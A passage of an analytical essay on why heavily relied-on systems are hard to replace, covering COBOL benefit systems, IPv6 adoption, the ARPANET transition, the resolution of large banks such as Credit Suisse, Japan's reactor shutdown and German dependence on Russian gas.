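Keeping an old system can look cheap until conditions change. In *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, Navarrete (2026) tried to measure the cost in the United States, where the 2020 pandemic brought a record number of unemployment claims. Congress also widened eligibility and added $600 a week to benefits, so states had to change their software while handling the surge in claims.

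Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, compared 28 states whose benefit systems used COBOL with 22 that had replaced it. He looked at daily credit and debit card spending before and after the national emergency declaration of 13 March 2020. His method controls for fixed differences between states and for shocks that hit every state on the same day. If spending in the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel, the gap that opened after the declaration is the effect of the old systems.

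Spending fell by 4.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states. But those states leaned Democratic, and their residents were more cautious about COVID-19 and stayed at home more. When Navarrete used each state's 2016 Republican vote to control for this, the gap shrank to 2.8 points. With further controls, it was between 2.4 and 2.8 points.

He converts the 2.8 points into a loss of at least $40 billion in output over four months. Wisconsin signed a modernisation contract worth up to $16.5 million. If every state using COBOL paid the same, the total would be about $460 million, less than 1.2% of the estimated loss. Projects like these often run over budget, but even at ten times the price, replacement would have cost far less than the estimated loss.

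The $40 billion estimate may be too high, though. The share of payments more than 70 days late rose only 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states. Navarrete cites Ganong and colleagues' finding that the whole $600 supplement raised national spending by 2.7 percent. It's hard to see how a modest difference in delays could reduce spending by about as much as the entire supplement raised it. Navarrete replies that his delay figures leave out the time people spent trying to file and the people who gave up, and that lost spending spreads through the local economy. Those effects could partly explain why the estimate is so large, but so could political and behavioural differences between the states.

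COBOL is also a proxy here for an old system in general, including poor websites and manual checks. States that had replaced it struggled as well. From July to October 2020, at least a fifth of first payments in both groups came more than 70 days late. Before the pandemic, the COBOL states had fewer long delays than the others, so a state official in 2019 would have seen little reason to pay for a new system.

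### Is AI shortening replacement time?

An AI model can explain a COBOL program in plain English or rewrite it in a newer language such as Java far faster than a person can. That helps with two of the obstacles, the rules that exist only in code and the shortage of people who can read it. In 2023, Fortune covered generative AI as a remedy for banks' old code.

An old system that still runs also helps programmers check its replacement. They can feed both systems the same past claims or payments and compare the results, and an AI tool can keep correcting the new code until the results match. But this tests only situations like those in the records. A perfect copy of Wisconsin's system, checked against its claims from 2019, could still have failed in 2020, when the number of claims and the rules both changed.

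How much time this saves depends on how much of a project consists of reading and writing code. If that share is w, and AI makes this part k times faster, a project that used to take R months now takes

R × (1 − w + w / k).

Suppose a replacement takes 60 months, coding accounts for 30 percent of that time, and AI makes coding ten times faster. The project still takes about 44 months, and even instant coding would only cut it to 42. If AI also makes testing and data transfer ten times faster, so that the speedup covers 70 percent of the original time, the project takes about 22 months. The percentages are invented, but they show why a tenfold speedup in programming needn't make the whole replacement nearly ten times faster.

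The bank cases suggest that w may be fairly low for translation alone. TSB's data moved without error, but configuration, capacity and coding faults that testing had not caught caused problems. Commonwealth Bank's recent move to the cloud took 18 months, after several years of evaluation, even though the bank had moved off its oldest systems a decade earlier. Testing involved 54 crews, and unstable test environments repeatedly caused problems.

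AI could also help with that work. Software is good at checking whether two data centres have the same settings, and such a check might have spared TSB much of its disruption. Contracts, budgets, approvals and the decision to begin are harder to speed up. Some of the agencies on GAO's list put off that decision for years.

For these reasons, lines of code translated and programmers' hours saved are poor measures of progress, though convenient for a company selling the tools. A supplier could truthfully report translating millions of lines for a bank whose old mainframe still handled every payment. Replacement time ends only when the new system has taken over the work and the owner can switch the old one off.

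## Why has IPv6 not replaced IPv4?

A bank can replace its COBOL systems without waiting for other banks, but a network will find it harder to leave the internet's old addressing system alone, because its users need to reach machines that belong to other people. Engineers designed Internet Protocol version 6 (IPv6) in the 1990s to replace version 4 (IPv4), and about half of internet users now have it. But networks still need IPv4, and there is no general date for switching it off.

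### Two kinds of address

Every packet of data on the internet carries the numerical addresses of its sender and its destination. IPv4 addresses are 32 bits long, which allows about 4.3 billion of them. IPv6 addresses are 128 bits long, which allows about 340 trillion trillion trillion.

Geoff Huston, chief scientist at APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, writes in *The IPv6 transition* (2024) that the internet was doubling in size every year by 1990, and that one forecast had an important class of address blocks running out in 1994. Engineers delayed the shortage by giving each network blocks closer in size to what it needed. In 1994 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, chose IPv6 as the lasting solution.

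IPv6's engineers deliberately changed little except the length of the address, so it was no faster or more secure than IPv4. A network that installed it paid immediately for protection against a future shortage of addresses.

The longer addresses also made the two versions incompatible. A machine that supports only IPv4 cannot process an IPv6 packet, and its own packets have no room for a 128-bit address. An IPv6-only laptop therefore cannot reach an IPv4-only website directly, even if every cable and router between them can carry both kinds of traffic.

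The original plan was for every machine to run both IPv4 and IPv6 (known as dual stack) until nobody needed IPv4. But a dual-stack machine still uses an IPv4 address, so, as APNIC (2012) pointed out, everyone had to finish adding IPv6 before the IPv4 addresses ran out.

Another method is translation, in which a device between the two machines converts one kind of packet into the other. This lets a phone company give its customers only IPv6 addresses, but the translator needs IPv4 addresses to reach older sites. Early users also tried tunnels, which wrap IPv6 packets inside IPv4 ones. One automatic version, 6to4, failed on roughly 20 to 30 percent of connections, and another, Teredo, failed on roughly 40 percent. These failures gave IPv6 itself a bad reputation.

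### How address sharing removed the pressure

Network address translation (NAT) lets many devices share one IPv4 address. A home router gives each phone and laptop a private address, then replaces it with the household's public address in outgoing traffic. The router uses port numbers, 16-bit labels with about 65,000 possible values, to tell the connections apart. Internet providers also use NAT to put many households behind one address.

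By late 2024, some 20 billion devices were using about 3 billion IPv4 addresses, or roughly seven devices per address. Websites also share addresses. A browser names the site it wants when it opens an encrypted connection, so one address can serve many sites.

A provider could benefit from installing NAT at once, whatever others did, but the benefit of IPv6 depended on others supporting it too, a network effect like those in Arthur's model. Software developers had little reason to support IPv6 until operating systems did, operating system makers until internet providers did, and providers until there was software to use it. Operating system makers eventually added support first, but their users still had few IPv6 networks to connect to.

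The price of IPv4 addresses suggests that sharing them eased the shortage. Companies can buy addresses from one another, and after a sharp rise in 2021 the price settled at around $30 to $40 in 2024. Huston concludes that buyers were no longer paying extra for scarcity. At $35, an address shared by seven devices costs $5 per device, which is a weak incentive to rebuild a network.

### Three decades of adoption

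The Internet Engineering Task Force published the first IPv6 specification in 1995 and made IPv6 a full internet standard in 2017. For most of its first fifteen years, few people used it. The central pool of unallocated IPv4 addresses ran out at the start of 2011, and APNIC exhausted its general stock that April. Mobile companies were also moving to 4G, which let them run both IPv4 and IPv6 at no extra cost. IPv6 deployment rose from 0.5 percent in 2012 to 17.4 percent at the start of 2018.

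The share of Google's users who reach its services over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 percent, according to *18 Years Later, IPv6 Reaches Majority* (Ford, 2026). APNIC's figure on 23 April was 42 percent. APNIC uses small tests in online advertisements to check whether people's devices can use IPv6, then weights each economy's result by its estimated number of internet users. *Google hits 50% IPv6* (APNIC, 2026) attributes most of the gap to this weighting and suggests treating the two figures as the ends of a likely range.

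IPv6's share can look very different when measured by traffic. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, objected that Google's number mostly reflects people watching YouTube, and that IPv6 made up only about 10 percent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle, where networks connect to each other. But Jordi Palet noted in a comment on the APNIC article that big companies keep copies of popular videos inside internet providers' own networks. Millions of people can watch a video over IPv6 while it crosses an exchange only once, so exchange traffic probably understates IPv6 use.

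### Why high adoption does not make IPv4 removable

All the user figures count people who have gained IPv6, but hardly any of those people can do without IPv4. They would also need every service they use to be reachable over IPv6. If u is the share of users who have IPv6 and s the share of websites that offer it, the share of user–website pairs that would fail without IPv4 is

1 − u × s.

In 2024, 47 percent of the top 1,000 websites were reachable over IPv6. By APNIC's figures, 42 percent of users could reach them that way. Without IPv4, about 80 percent of user-website pairs (1 − 0.42 × 0.47) would fail to connect. Even if both shares reached 90 percent, 19 percent of pairs would still fail.

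This estimate of dependence is crude because it assumes that users with IPv6 are no more likely than others to visit sites with IPv6, and it counts a minor website as heavily as YouTube. Several of the biggest services already work over IPv6, so the share of internet use that would stop without IPv4 is probably much lower. But people would still want IPv4 back if they could reach YouTube and not their bank.

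### The American government's deadline

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has set IPv6 deadlines for federal agencies since 2005. At first it asked agencies only to add IPv6, and they were slow to do even that. CircleID's *Most U.S. Agencies Expected to Miss IPv6 Deadline* reported that 11 percent of 1,498 government domains had working IPv6 days before a deadline in September 2012.

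In November 2020 the OMB's director went further and ordered agencies to start giving up IPv4. *Completing the Transition to Internet Protocol Version 6 (IPv6)* (memorandum M-21-07; Vought, 2020) called running both versions "overly complex to maintain and unnecessary". It required 20 percent of the equipment and software using internet addresses on federal networks to be IPv6-only by the end of fiscal 2023, 50 percent a year later and 80 percent by 30 September 2025. Dual-stack machines did not count, because "IPv6-only" meant that IPv4 was no longer in use.

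The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, missed the first target by a wide margin. *The IRS Is Not Meeting Key Federal Requirements in Its Transition* (2024), an audit by the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, reports that 28 of the agency's more than 200,000 assets were IPv6-only at the end of fiscal 2023. The IRS had taken 18 of them offline because they had trouble communicating, and the other ten were in development or testing. Yet 13 of the 14 public-facing servers and services that the auditors reviewed could already use both IPv4 and IPv6.

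The IRS refused to make its public-facing systems IPv6-only, because that could cut off taxpayers and partners who had only IPv4. This is a good reason to keep IPv4 on those systems, and Vought had allowed IPv4 at the outer edge of a network. But the risk of cutting people off doesn't explain the lack of progress elsewhere. The IRS had no record of the trial it was supposed to complete by 2021, and ran one only after the auditors asked about it in November 2023.

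In HSToday's opinion piece *If Not Now, When?*, a former co-chair of the Federal IPv6 Task Force reports that no agency had publicly announced reaching 80 percent as of October 2025. The lack of announcements strongly suggests that agencies missed the target, but doesn't show by how much. The former co-chair blames old software with IPv4 addresses written into it, security tools that handled IPv6 badly, a shortage of trained staff and the lack of any penalty for being late, but still considers the timetable realistic and thinks agencies lacked the will to meet it. Agencies may well have lacked the will, but OMB also had no power over the outside partners whose systems still used IPv4.

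### Does the move have to finish?

Huston (2025) recalls in *What's going on with IPv6?* that in the early 1990s nobody could imagine the move to IPv6 taking more than five years. He now expects it to take about fifty. His 2024 article extends the trend since 2020 in a straight line, which reaches 100 percent use in late 2045. A reader of APNIC's 2026 article fitted a slightly faster trend of ten percentage points every three years, which would raise use from 42 percent to 100 percent by 2043. Neither date is a forecast of what network owners will decide, and in APNIC's data American use had been flat since 2019.

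Huston also questions whether the move to IPv6 needs to finish. The early internet gave each machine its own address so that any two could connect. Today most people use services that keep copies of their content in many places. A user's device looks up a service by name, and the service directs it to a nearby copy. Neither end needs a permanent address, so a larger supply of unique addresses is worth less than IPv6's designers expected. On this view, IPv6 has spread slowly because many companies can do without it, not because they are short-sighted. Huston suggests calling the transition complete once a provider can run a viable service without IPv4, even if others still use it.

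Those who want to complete the move to IPv6 point to the drawbacks of running both protocols. The HSToday piece argues that a dual-stack network gives attackers twice as many protocols to exploit. That is a reasonable concern, but the number of protocols doesn't show how many more break-ins occur. Sharing IPv4 addresses also causes problems. When thousands of customers share one address, a website may mistake their combined traffic for an automated attack and block them all.

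A reader calling himself Sok Puppette made a more basic objection to Huston's article. He argued that address sharing suits people who mostly visit large websites but makes it hard for two ordinary computers to connect without going through a big company. Huston, who partly shared his disappointment, replied that nobody is in charge of the internet and that individual customers have no power to change its direction.

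The critics make a good case that staying with IPv4 has costs, but Huston better explains why companies stay, because many of those costs fall on people who have no say in the decision. IPv6 is cheaper for some newer networks, including that of the Indian mobile company Reliance Jio, but these networks could grow for years without making IPv4 unnecessary elsewhere.

### The ARPANET's deadline in 1983

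IPv4 itself came into general use through a compulsory switch. The ARPANET, a US Defense Department computer network, had used an older protocol called NCP since its early years. *NCP/TCP transition plan* (Postel, 1981) gave its users about fourteen months, until 1 January 1983, to replace NCP with TCP/IP, the set of protocols that includes IPv4. Postel expected the number of computers attached to the network to grow from 200 to 250 in the last year of the transition.

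Machines that ran only one protocol would need a relay to reach machines that ran only the other. Postel estimated the load on the relays by multiplying the number of machines in one group by the number in the other. If 200 machines had split evenly, the load would have been 100 × 100 = 10,000. Because he expected most machines to run both protocols for a while, he projected a peak of 3,825. He planned to shut down the relays on the same day as NCP.

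The network's operators could enforce the date because they controlled the switches that carried everyone's traffic. According to BTW Media, they rehearsed by blocking NCP for four hours in October 1982 and for a full day in both November and December. Cerf, one of the designers of TCP/IP, recalls in *NCP to TCP/IP Transition* (2009) that they did this to show that they could block NCP.

Many hosts were still not ready. Westine, Smallberg and Postel (1983), in *Summary of Smallberg surveys*, counted how many accepted a remote login over TCP/IP. On 28 December 1982, 95 of 314 did, or 30 percent. A week later, after the cut-off, 151 of 315 did, and by 22 February 190 of 325. Westine, Smallberg and Postel thought the share could reach 89 percent at most, because some hosts didn't offer remote login. The counts also covered other networks, so they are only a rough guide to the ARPANET. Chiappa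 (2018), in *Grace Hopper, Unix epoch, ARPAnet converted to TCP/IP*, remembers most ARPANET hosts running both protocols before the cut-off. Some may have installed TCP/IP without yet offering logins over it.

Malis, the engineer who enforced the change, spent New Year's Day turning off NCP for one host after another and taking calls from unhappy site managers (*Question*, 2020). Sites facing severe disruption could apply for more time. BTW Media counts 44 entries on the list of exempted addresses, most of them due to convert by 1 February and the last by 1 May. According to Living Internet, some sites without working replacements were cut off for as long as three months. Alex McKenzie, replying to Malis, said the conversion ended in June 1983.

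In the working model's terms, the slowest sites had a replacement time of about nineteen months but a warning time of fourteen. Exemptions extended the warning time for some of these sites, and the others had an interruption. A research network could tolerate interruptions more easily than today's banks and hospitals could.

In his 2012 slides, Huston raised the idea of a similar "flag day" for IPv6, when everyone would change at once, much as Sweden changed its driving side overnight in 1967. But nobody controls all of today's internet, and billions of devices would have to be ready. Like the federal agencies' decisions to put off replacing old systems, the slow spread of IPv6 doesn't show how long a compulsory move would take.

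The ARPANET removed its old protocol when fewer than a third of the surveyed hosts accepted logins over the new one. IPv6 has already reached a larger share of users, but IPv4 still cannot be removed. Adoption is a poor guide to whether an old technology can be withdrawn, because it doesn't show who can order the change or whether everyone else must comply.

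## What makes a bank too big to fail?

A government can close a bank in an evening, whereas nobody can order the whole internet off IPv4. More than 1,600 American banks failed between 1980 and 1994, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *FDIC Chair Discusses Three Financial Crises and Lessons for the Future*. People call a bank "too big to fail" when a government has the power to close it but may not accept the consequences, although size is only part of the reason.

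### What stops when a bank closes

A bank holds its customers' money, makes their payments and lends to them. If it closes without preparation, all of this stops at once. A company with its payroll account there can't pay its staff or its suppliers, even suppliers that use a different bank. Other firms lose credit they were counting on for next month's bills. Depositors may eventually get most of their money back, but many need it within days.

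The damage can also spread to other banks. Some will have lent money to the failed bank. Others may have lost nothing but look similar, so their depositors withdraw money as a precaution. Even a healthy bank can't survive that for long, because it has lent out most of its deposits for years at a time.

Rival banks can't quickly take over a failed bank's customers either. TSB needed more than two years to move its customers to a new platform, even with the old one still working. A buyer can avoid this delay by taking over the whole bank, with its staff and computers still working, but it must be able to absorb the losses.

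### A rescue and a bankruptcy

Continental Illinois was the largest bank in Chicago, with about $41 billion in assets at the end of 1983. It had grown quickly by making risky loans, especially to energy companies, and most of its deposits were uninsured. In May 1984 the uninsured depositors began to withdraw their money. *Origins of Too Big to Fail Policy*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, describes the rescue. The Federal Reserve lent the bank money, while the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures American deposits, put in capital, took over bad loans and guaranteed the bank's creditors.

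That September, Comptroller of the Currency Todd Conover, who supervised national banks, told Congress that the government would not currently let any of the 11 largest banks fail. The think tank R Street notes that Continental's shareholders lost everything and most of its board had to leave, so the rescue mainly protected creditors. But critics argued that large banks would now take bigger risks and borrow more cheaply than small ones, according to Federal Reserve History's *Continental Illinois*.

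In September 2008 the American government let Lehman Brothers, an investment bank with more than $600 billion in assets, go bankrupt. A money market fund that held Lehman's debt could no longer repay investors in full, and investors rushed to withdraw their money from similar funds. The day after the bankruptcy, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend up to $85 billion to the insurer AIG to stop it from failing too.

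Governments did not want to repeat either experience. In 2011 the G20 countries endorsed reforms that would let a large bank fail without a bailout or a panic. Regulators first had to decide which banks the reforms should cover.

### The Basel score

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international banking standards, scores the world's largest banks every year. Its *Global systemically important banks* weights five categories at 20 percent each.

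| Category | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures, such as loans and securities |
| Cross-border activity | Claims and debts abroad |
| Interconnectedness | Lending to and borrowing from other financial firms, and securities issued |
| Substitutability | Assets held for clients, payments, underwriting and trading volume |
| Complexity | Privately traded derivatives, assets that are hard to value, and securities held for trading or sale |

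For each item, a bank scores

(bank's amount / total for all banks in the sample) × 10,000.

A bank with 3 percent of the total therefore gets 300 points, which the Committee calls basis points. The Committee averages the items within each category, giving some in the substitutability category less weight, and then averages the five categories. A bank that reaches 130 points goes on the list of global systemically important banks, so one with 1.3 percent of every total would just qualify. The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the bank is to fail.

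The substitutability category comes closest to measuring how long a bank would take to replace, but it measures market share. A bank may handle a large share of payments while its rivals have plenty of spare capacity, or a small share that nobody else could take on.

The Committee also caps this category at 500 points, so it can add no more than 100 to the final score. Suppose a bank handled 30 percent of the sample's payments and held 30 percent of the assets that clients entrust to banks, but did nothing else. Those two items make up two thirds of the category, so without the cap the bank would score 2,000 points in the category and 400 overall. With the cap, it would score 100 overall and stay off the list. The Committee introduced the cap because the category was raising the scores of banks that dominate such services more than it had intended. Supervisors can still use their judgment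 to add a bank, though the Committee expects them to do so rarely.

The cut-off is also relative, so if every bank doubled in size, no score would change, although each failure would probably do more harm. According to the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)* figures, 1.3 percent of the sample's total exposures rose from about €860 billion at the end of 2013 to €1,460 billion at the end of 2024. So 130 points is an administrative threshold for stricter rules, and nobody has shown that closing a bank becomes unacceptable at that score.

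A bank on the list of global systemically important banks must hold extra common equity tier 1 capital (CET1), which is mostly shareholders' money. The extra capital ranges from 1 percent of the bank's risk-weighted assets to 3.5 percent for a systemic importance score of 530 or more. The bank must also issue enough long-term debt to absorb losses, and regulators must plan for its failure. *2026全球系统重要性银行名单公布* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, reports that the list published in November 2026 has 29 banks. JPMorgan Chase is the only bank in the group with the second-highest capital requirement, and no bank is in the highest group.

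### How long would other banks need?

European rules take into account a bank's individual functions as well as the bank as a whole. A function is "critical" if the bank provides it to outsiders and its sudden loss would probably seriously harm the economy or confidence in the financial system. For example, a bank's payment services might be critical while its investment advice is not.

Part of the test is whether other providers could take over the function. Banks and regulators consider how many other providers exist, whether they have the capacity and incentive to expand, and what would stop them. They also estimate how long it would take customers to switch and competitors to take over, and judge whether that is fast enough to prevent significant disruption.

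The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU authority that plans for large bank failures in the euro area, clarified in *Time for substitution* how to measure how long it takes to replace a failing bank's services. The period ends when all the bank's clients have found another provider themselves or have received similar services through a transfer of the whole business, whichever is quicker.

This is very close to replacement time. Because the test assumes a sudden loss, warning time is zero, and the working model reduces to

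replacement time ≤ tolerable interruption.

Counting all clients is a strict standard, like requiring 100 percent of air bag repairs instead of 99. But the test covers only switching suppliers, because it assumes that other banks offer the same service. It would not measure how long a country needed to learn to manage without card payments. The estimate may also be too optimistic in a general crisis, when the banks meant to take over are in trouble themselves.

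It is reasonable to assume that a bank's customers will get no warning before it closes. If a government announced that a bank would close in six months, depositors would start withdrawing their money that day. A long warning gives users of most technologies time to prepare, but when depositors prepare this way, they can make the bank fail sooner. Regulators therefore have to do most of the preparation before anyone knows that a particular bank will close.

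### Planning for a weekend

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities around the world. Its *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), a review of that year's crises, describes resolution as managing a failing institution to limit harm to the financial system and public funds. Shareholders and some creditors take the losses, while vital services continue. The distinction between a company failing and its services stopping might also matter for a large AI supplier.

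One of the main tools is bail-in, which turns a bank's debts into shares. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, funded by 85 in deposits, 10 in bonds designed for bail-in and 5 in shareholders' money. It then loses 8. The shareholders lose their 5 and the bondholders lose 3. The authorities convert the remaining 7 in bonds into new shares, which leaves the bank with assets of 92, deposits of 85 and capital of 7. The depositors lose nothing, and the former bondholders own the bank.

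Even a bank with plenty of new capital can run out of cash if customers keep leaving, because it can't sell its loans as quickly as depositors can withdraw. A resolution plan therefore also needs a public lender that can temporarily supply very large sums.

For each globally important bank, regulators from the main countries where it operates jointly prepare a plan for handling its failure. They usually aim to carry it out over a weekend, because customers can tolerate a bank being closed on a Sunday. The weekend is becoming less dependable for this purpose, since people can move money by phone at any hour. Silicon Valley Bank's British subsidiary lost about 30 percent of its deposits in five or six hours on a Friday in March 2023.

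### Silicon Valley Bank was not on the list

The American parent served technology companies and their investors, and had about $209 billion in assets. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of about $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were due to withdraw another $100 billion the following morning. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March.

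The FDIC began with an ordinary closure, making insured deposits available and promising uninsured depositors part of their money within a week. But Signature Bank, in New York, was suffering a run too. On Sunday 12 March the authorities invoked a "systemic risk exception", which let the FDIC protect every depositor at both banks. The exception requires the approval of the FDIC, the Federal Reserve and the Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President. The FDIC put the cost of covering the uninsured deposits at $15.8 billion, which the law requires it to recover from other banks.

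Silicon Valley Bank was too small even to be in the sample of banks that the Basel Committee scores. Its assets were about 0.19 percent of the sample's total exposures, which would have given it a size score of roughly 19 points. According to the FSB, the American authorities acted mainly because other banks had similar businesses and funding, so their depositors might have run too.

The Basel score measures importance to the world economy, so it was not designed to flag a bank that matters a great deal to one country but scores below 130 points. The United States has no separate list of domestically important banks. Silicon Valley Bank had filed its first resolution plan only in December 2022, and the FDIC was still reviewing it when the bank failed. Signature had not filed one.

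First Republic, another Californian bank, was slightly larger than Silicon Valley Bank and failed seven weeks later. The authorities did not need the exception, because JPMorgan Chase took over all of First Republic's deposits and opened its offices as JPMorgan branches the same morning. Whether a government can accept a bank's closure therefore seems to depend heavily on how nervous other banks' depositors are that week and whether a buyer is ready, and an annual score can include neither.

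### Credit Suisse had a plan

Credit Suisse was on the list, and regulators had been preparing for its failure for months. After years of scandals and losses, customers withdrew about CHF 130 billion between October and late December 2022. A second run began on 15 March 2023, after the American bank failures and a large shareholder's statement that it would not invest more.

By the weekend, FINMA, the Swiss financial supervisor, had a resolution ready to sign. It would have wiped out the shareholders, turned more than CHF 50 billion of debt into capital and installed new management. According to the FSB, the bank would have reopened on Monday 20 March with CET1 capital at about 44 percent of risk-weighted assets, several times what the rules required. FINMA had cut the time it needed to carry out the plan from 7–10 days to five.

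On Sunday 19 March the Swiss government instead announced that UBS, the country's other global bank, would take over Credit Suisse. UBS paid CHF 3 billion in its own shares. The government agreed to cover up to CHF 9 billion of losses on certain assets after UBS had borne the first CHF 5 billion. It also used an emergency decree to let the merger proceed without a vote by either bank's shareholders. FINMA cancelled about CHF 16 billion of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds.

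The Parliamentary Investigation Committee's *Conduct of federal authorities in the context of the Credit Suisse crisis* (2024) found that the authorities had three fully developed options that Sunday: the UBS takeover, FINMA's restructuring and temporary public ownership. They thought the restructuring was risky because they feared that imposing losses on bondholders in such nervous markets would cause trouble elsewhere, and they doubted that customers would trust the reopened bank. Credit Suisse had met its capital requirements throughout the run, so it was not obvious that more capital would bring customers back.

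US securities law was also an obstacle, because many of the bondholders were American and converting their bonds into shares would have counted as a sale. The bank would have needed to register the new shares or show that an exemption applied. FINMA believed it had a solution, but staff at the US securities regulator warned that a bank would struggle to prepare the necessary disclosures over a weekend.

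The Parliamentary Investigation Committee judged the merger appropriate in the circumstances. It also found that Switzerland lacked a standing public scheme for lending to a bank in resolution. The FSB had recommended such a scheme in 2016, but the Swiss government did not settle its main features until spring 2022 and had to create it by emergency order in March 2023. The state and the central bank made CHF 257 billion available, and the central bank says it provided CHF 168 billion.

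### Did the reforms work?

In its own 2021 evaluation, the FSB concluded that the reforms had made large banks more resilient and easier to resolve, and that the benefits outweighed the costs, though it found gaps. No bank on the list had failed since the reforms, so the FSB was judging preparations for a failure.

The events of 2023 partly support it. In October 2022 Credit Suisse had enough liquid assets to survive its first run without help from the central bank. When it failed, the authorities had an alternative to a bailout. UBS gave up the government's loss guarantee in August 2023 without using it, and Credit Suisse had already repaid the state-backed loans. In the United States, shareholders of the failed banks lost their investments. The Financial Stability Board concluded that its framework was sound because it had given the Swiss authorities a workable plan, even though they chose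 a different one.

Critics can answer that the reforms were meant for exactly such a weekend, and that the authorities set the plan aside. Switzerland's finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said she was not willing to let her country be the first to experiment with closing a global bank, according to BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023). Every government has a similar reason to let another country go first. Rescue by merger also makes the surviving bank larger, which can make the next failure harder to handle.

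Much of the disagreement is about whether a bail-in would have spread panic. The FSB interviewed 13 large investors, most of whom had expected Credit Suisse to go into resolution and thought its problems were specific to the bank. A Swiss expert group likewise reported that most of the people it interviewed thought a wider crisis was considerably less likely than the central bank and finance ministry did. But the investors spoke to the FSB in July 2023, after markets had calmed, and would not have been held responsible for a mistake. The FSB accepts that nobody can now tell how large the effect would have been.

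The FSB was also reviewing its own framework, and the evidence doesn't fully support its conclusion. The Swiss plan shows that regulators can prepare to resolve a global bank within days, but not that the plan would have worked or that resolution was a real option. FINMA says it would have gone ahead with resolution if the merger talks had failed, but the Parliamentary Investigation Committee, after 79 hearings, could not establish what the authorities would have done and thought they had not agreed on a Plan B.

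### Swiss reform since the merger

Switzerland is trying to make UBS safer. On 23 September 2026 the upper house of parliament voted 29 to 16 to require UBS to back 90 percent of the value of its foreign subsidiaries with CET1 capital (trend, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). A lower-house committee supported the same figure on 24 November, by 13 votes to 12. UBS expects to need about $16 billion in extra capital if parliament approves the rule (Colliander, *Bakslag för UBS*, 2026).

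The rule addresses a weakness at Credit Suisse, whose parent company owned foreign subsidiaries of uncertain value. FINMA had granted the parent an accounting concession that kept the subsidiaries' falling value from reducing its reported capital. Without the concession, the parent's capital ratio would have fallen from 10 percent at the end of 2019 to 5 percent in the third quarter of 2022, below the legal minimum. Under the new rule, UBS would have to fund $9 billion of a $10 billion subsidiary with shareholders' money. It could then sell the subsidiary at a heavy loss during a crisis and still have most of the capital that supports the rest of the bank.

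Extra capital should make UBS less likely to fail and easier to break up, but it would not provide a buyer. In 2023 the authorities found no realistic buyer for Credit Suisse other than UBS, and Switzerland has no other global bank that could take over UBS.

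## When has heavy dependence been given up?

The Swiss authorities spent months preparing to close Credit Suisse, then chose a merger. Japan had no plan for doing without nuclear power, but it maintained its electricity supply after all its reactors went offline within fourteen months of the Fukushima accident. Other countries have given up Russian gas, replaced the chemicals in their refrigerators, changed the side of the road they drive on and stopped using a main supplier of their phone networks.

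### Japan without its reactors

Until 2011, Japan generated about 30 percent of its electricity from reactors and expected that share to reach at least 40 percent by 2017, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Japan*. In March of that year, an earthquake and tsunami caused meltdowns at the Fukushima Daiichi plant.

After the Fukushima accident in March 2011, Japanese operators could not get approval to restart reactors that had stopped for inspection, which each reactor must do about every thirteen months. The last of the country's 54 reactors stopped in May 2012, although the government had not ordered the whole fleet to close. Japan therefore had more than a year's warning, but nobody had set a date for the full shutdown.

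Existing power stations filled most of the gap. Utilities had spare gas-fired capacity and seldom-used old oil-fired plants that they could bring into use as the reactors stopped. They imported much more liquefied natural gas (LNG) by ship. Customers also used less electricity. In the summer of 2011 the government ordered large users around Tokyo and in the north-east to cut their peak demand by 15 percent. It let two reactors near Osaka restart in July 2012 because it feared shortages there, but Japan had no nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015.

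In the loss formula, dependence was about 0.3, but other means could replace almost all the lost output at once. The cost was mainly extra fuel, which Japan's trade ministry put at about ¥3.6 trillion (roughly $36 billion) in the 2013 fiscal year. Electricity prices rose, and the economist Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that the higher prices led to at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014, because people heated their homes less in very cold weather.

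Japan has taken much longer to return to nuclear power than it took to leave it. By April 2026 it had restarted 15 reactors, with a combined capacity of 14.6 gigawatts, out of the 33 that remain, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum (JAIF). The latest was a unit at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, one of the largest nuclear plants in the world. The owner has yet to decide what to do with five of the plant's seven reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Japan’s TEPCO resumes operations; Monday earthquake triggers response* (2026).

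Japan could do without its reactors for years, but its leaders were not willing to give them up permanently. The US Energy Information Administration reports in *Nuclear reactor restart in Japan will likely displace natural gas electricity generation* (2026) that nuclear power supplied 9 percent of Japan's electricity in 2024 and gas supplied 33 percent. The restarted reactor alone could save about 1.3 million tons of imported liquefied natural gas a year. The government wants nuclear power to supply about 20 percent of electricity by 2040, which would take up to 30 reactors.

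### Germany and Russian gas

In early 2022 Germany bought about 55 percent of its gas from Russia, and gas met more than a quarter of its energy needs. Russian gas looked much harder to replace than Russian oil or coal because it came through pipelines, and Germany had no terminals for importing liquefied natural gas. When Russia invaded Ukraine that February, Germans began to argue about whether they could stop buying Russian gas.

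German industry leaders said that giving up Russian gas would be ruinous. The chief executive of BASF, the world's largest chemical company and a heavy user of it, asked whether Germans knowingly wanted "to destroy our entire economy". Trade unions and business associations paid for studies that forecast output losses of 6 to 12 percent. The head of an industry-funded institute warned that up to three million more people could become unemployed.

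*What if?* (Bachmann, Baqaee and colleagues, 2022) forecast a much smaller loss, between 0.5 and 3 percent of GDP. Even the upper end was below the 4.5 percent Germany lost in 2020, during the pandemic. Chancellor Olaf Scholz said on television that relying on such mathematical models was irresponsible, and his government kept buying the gas.

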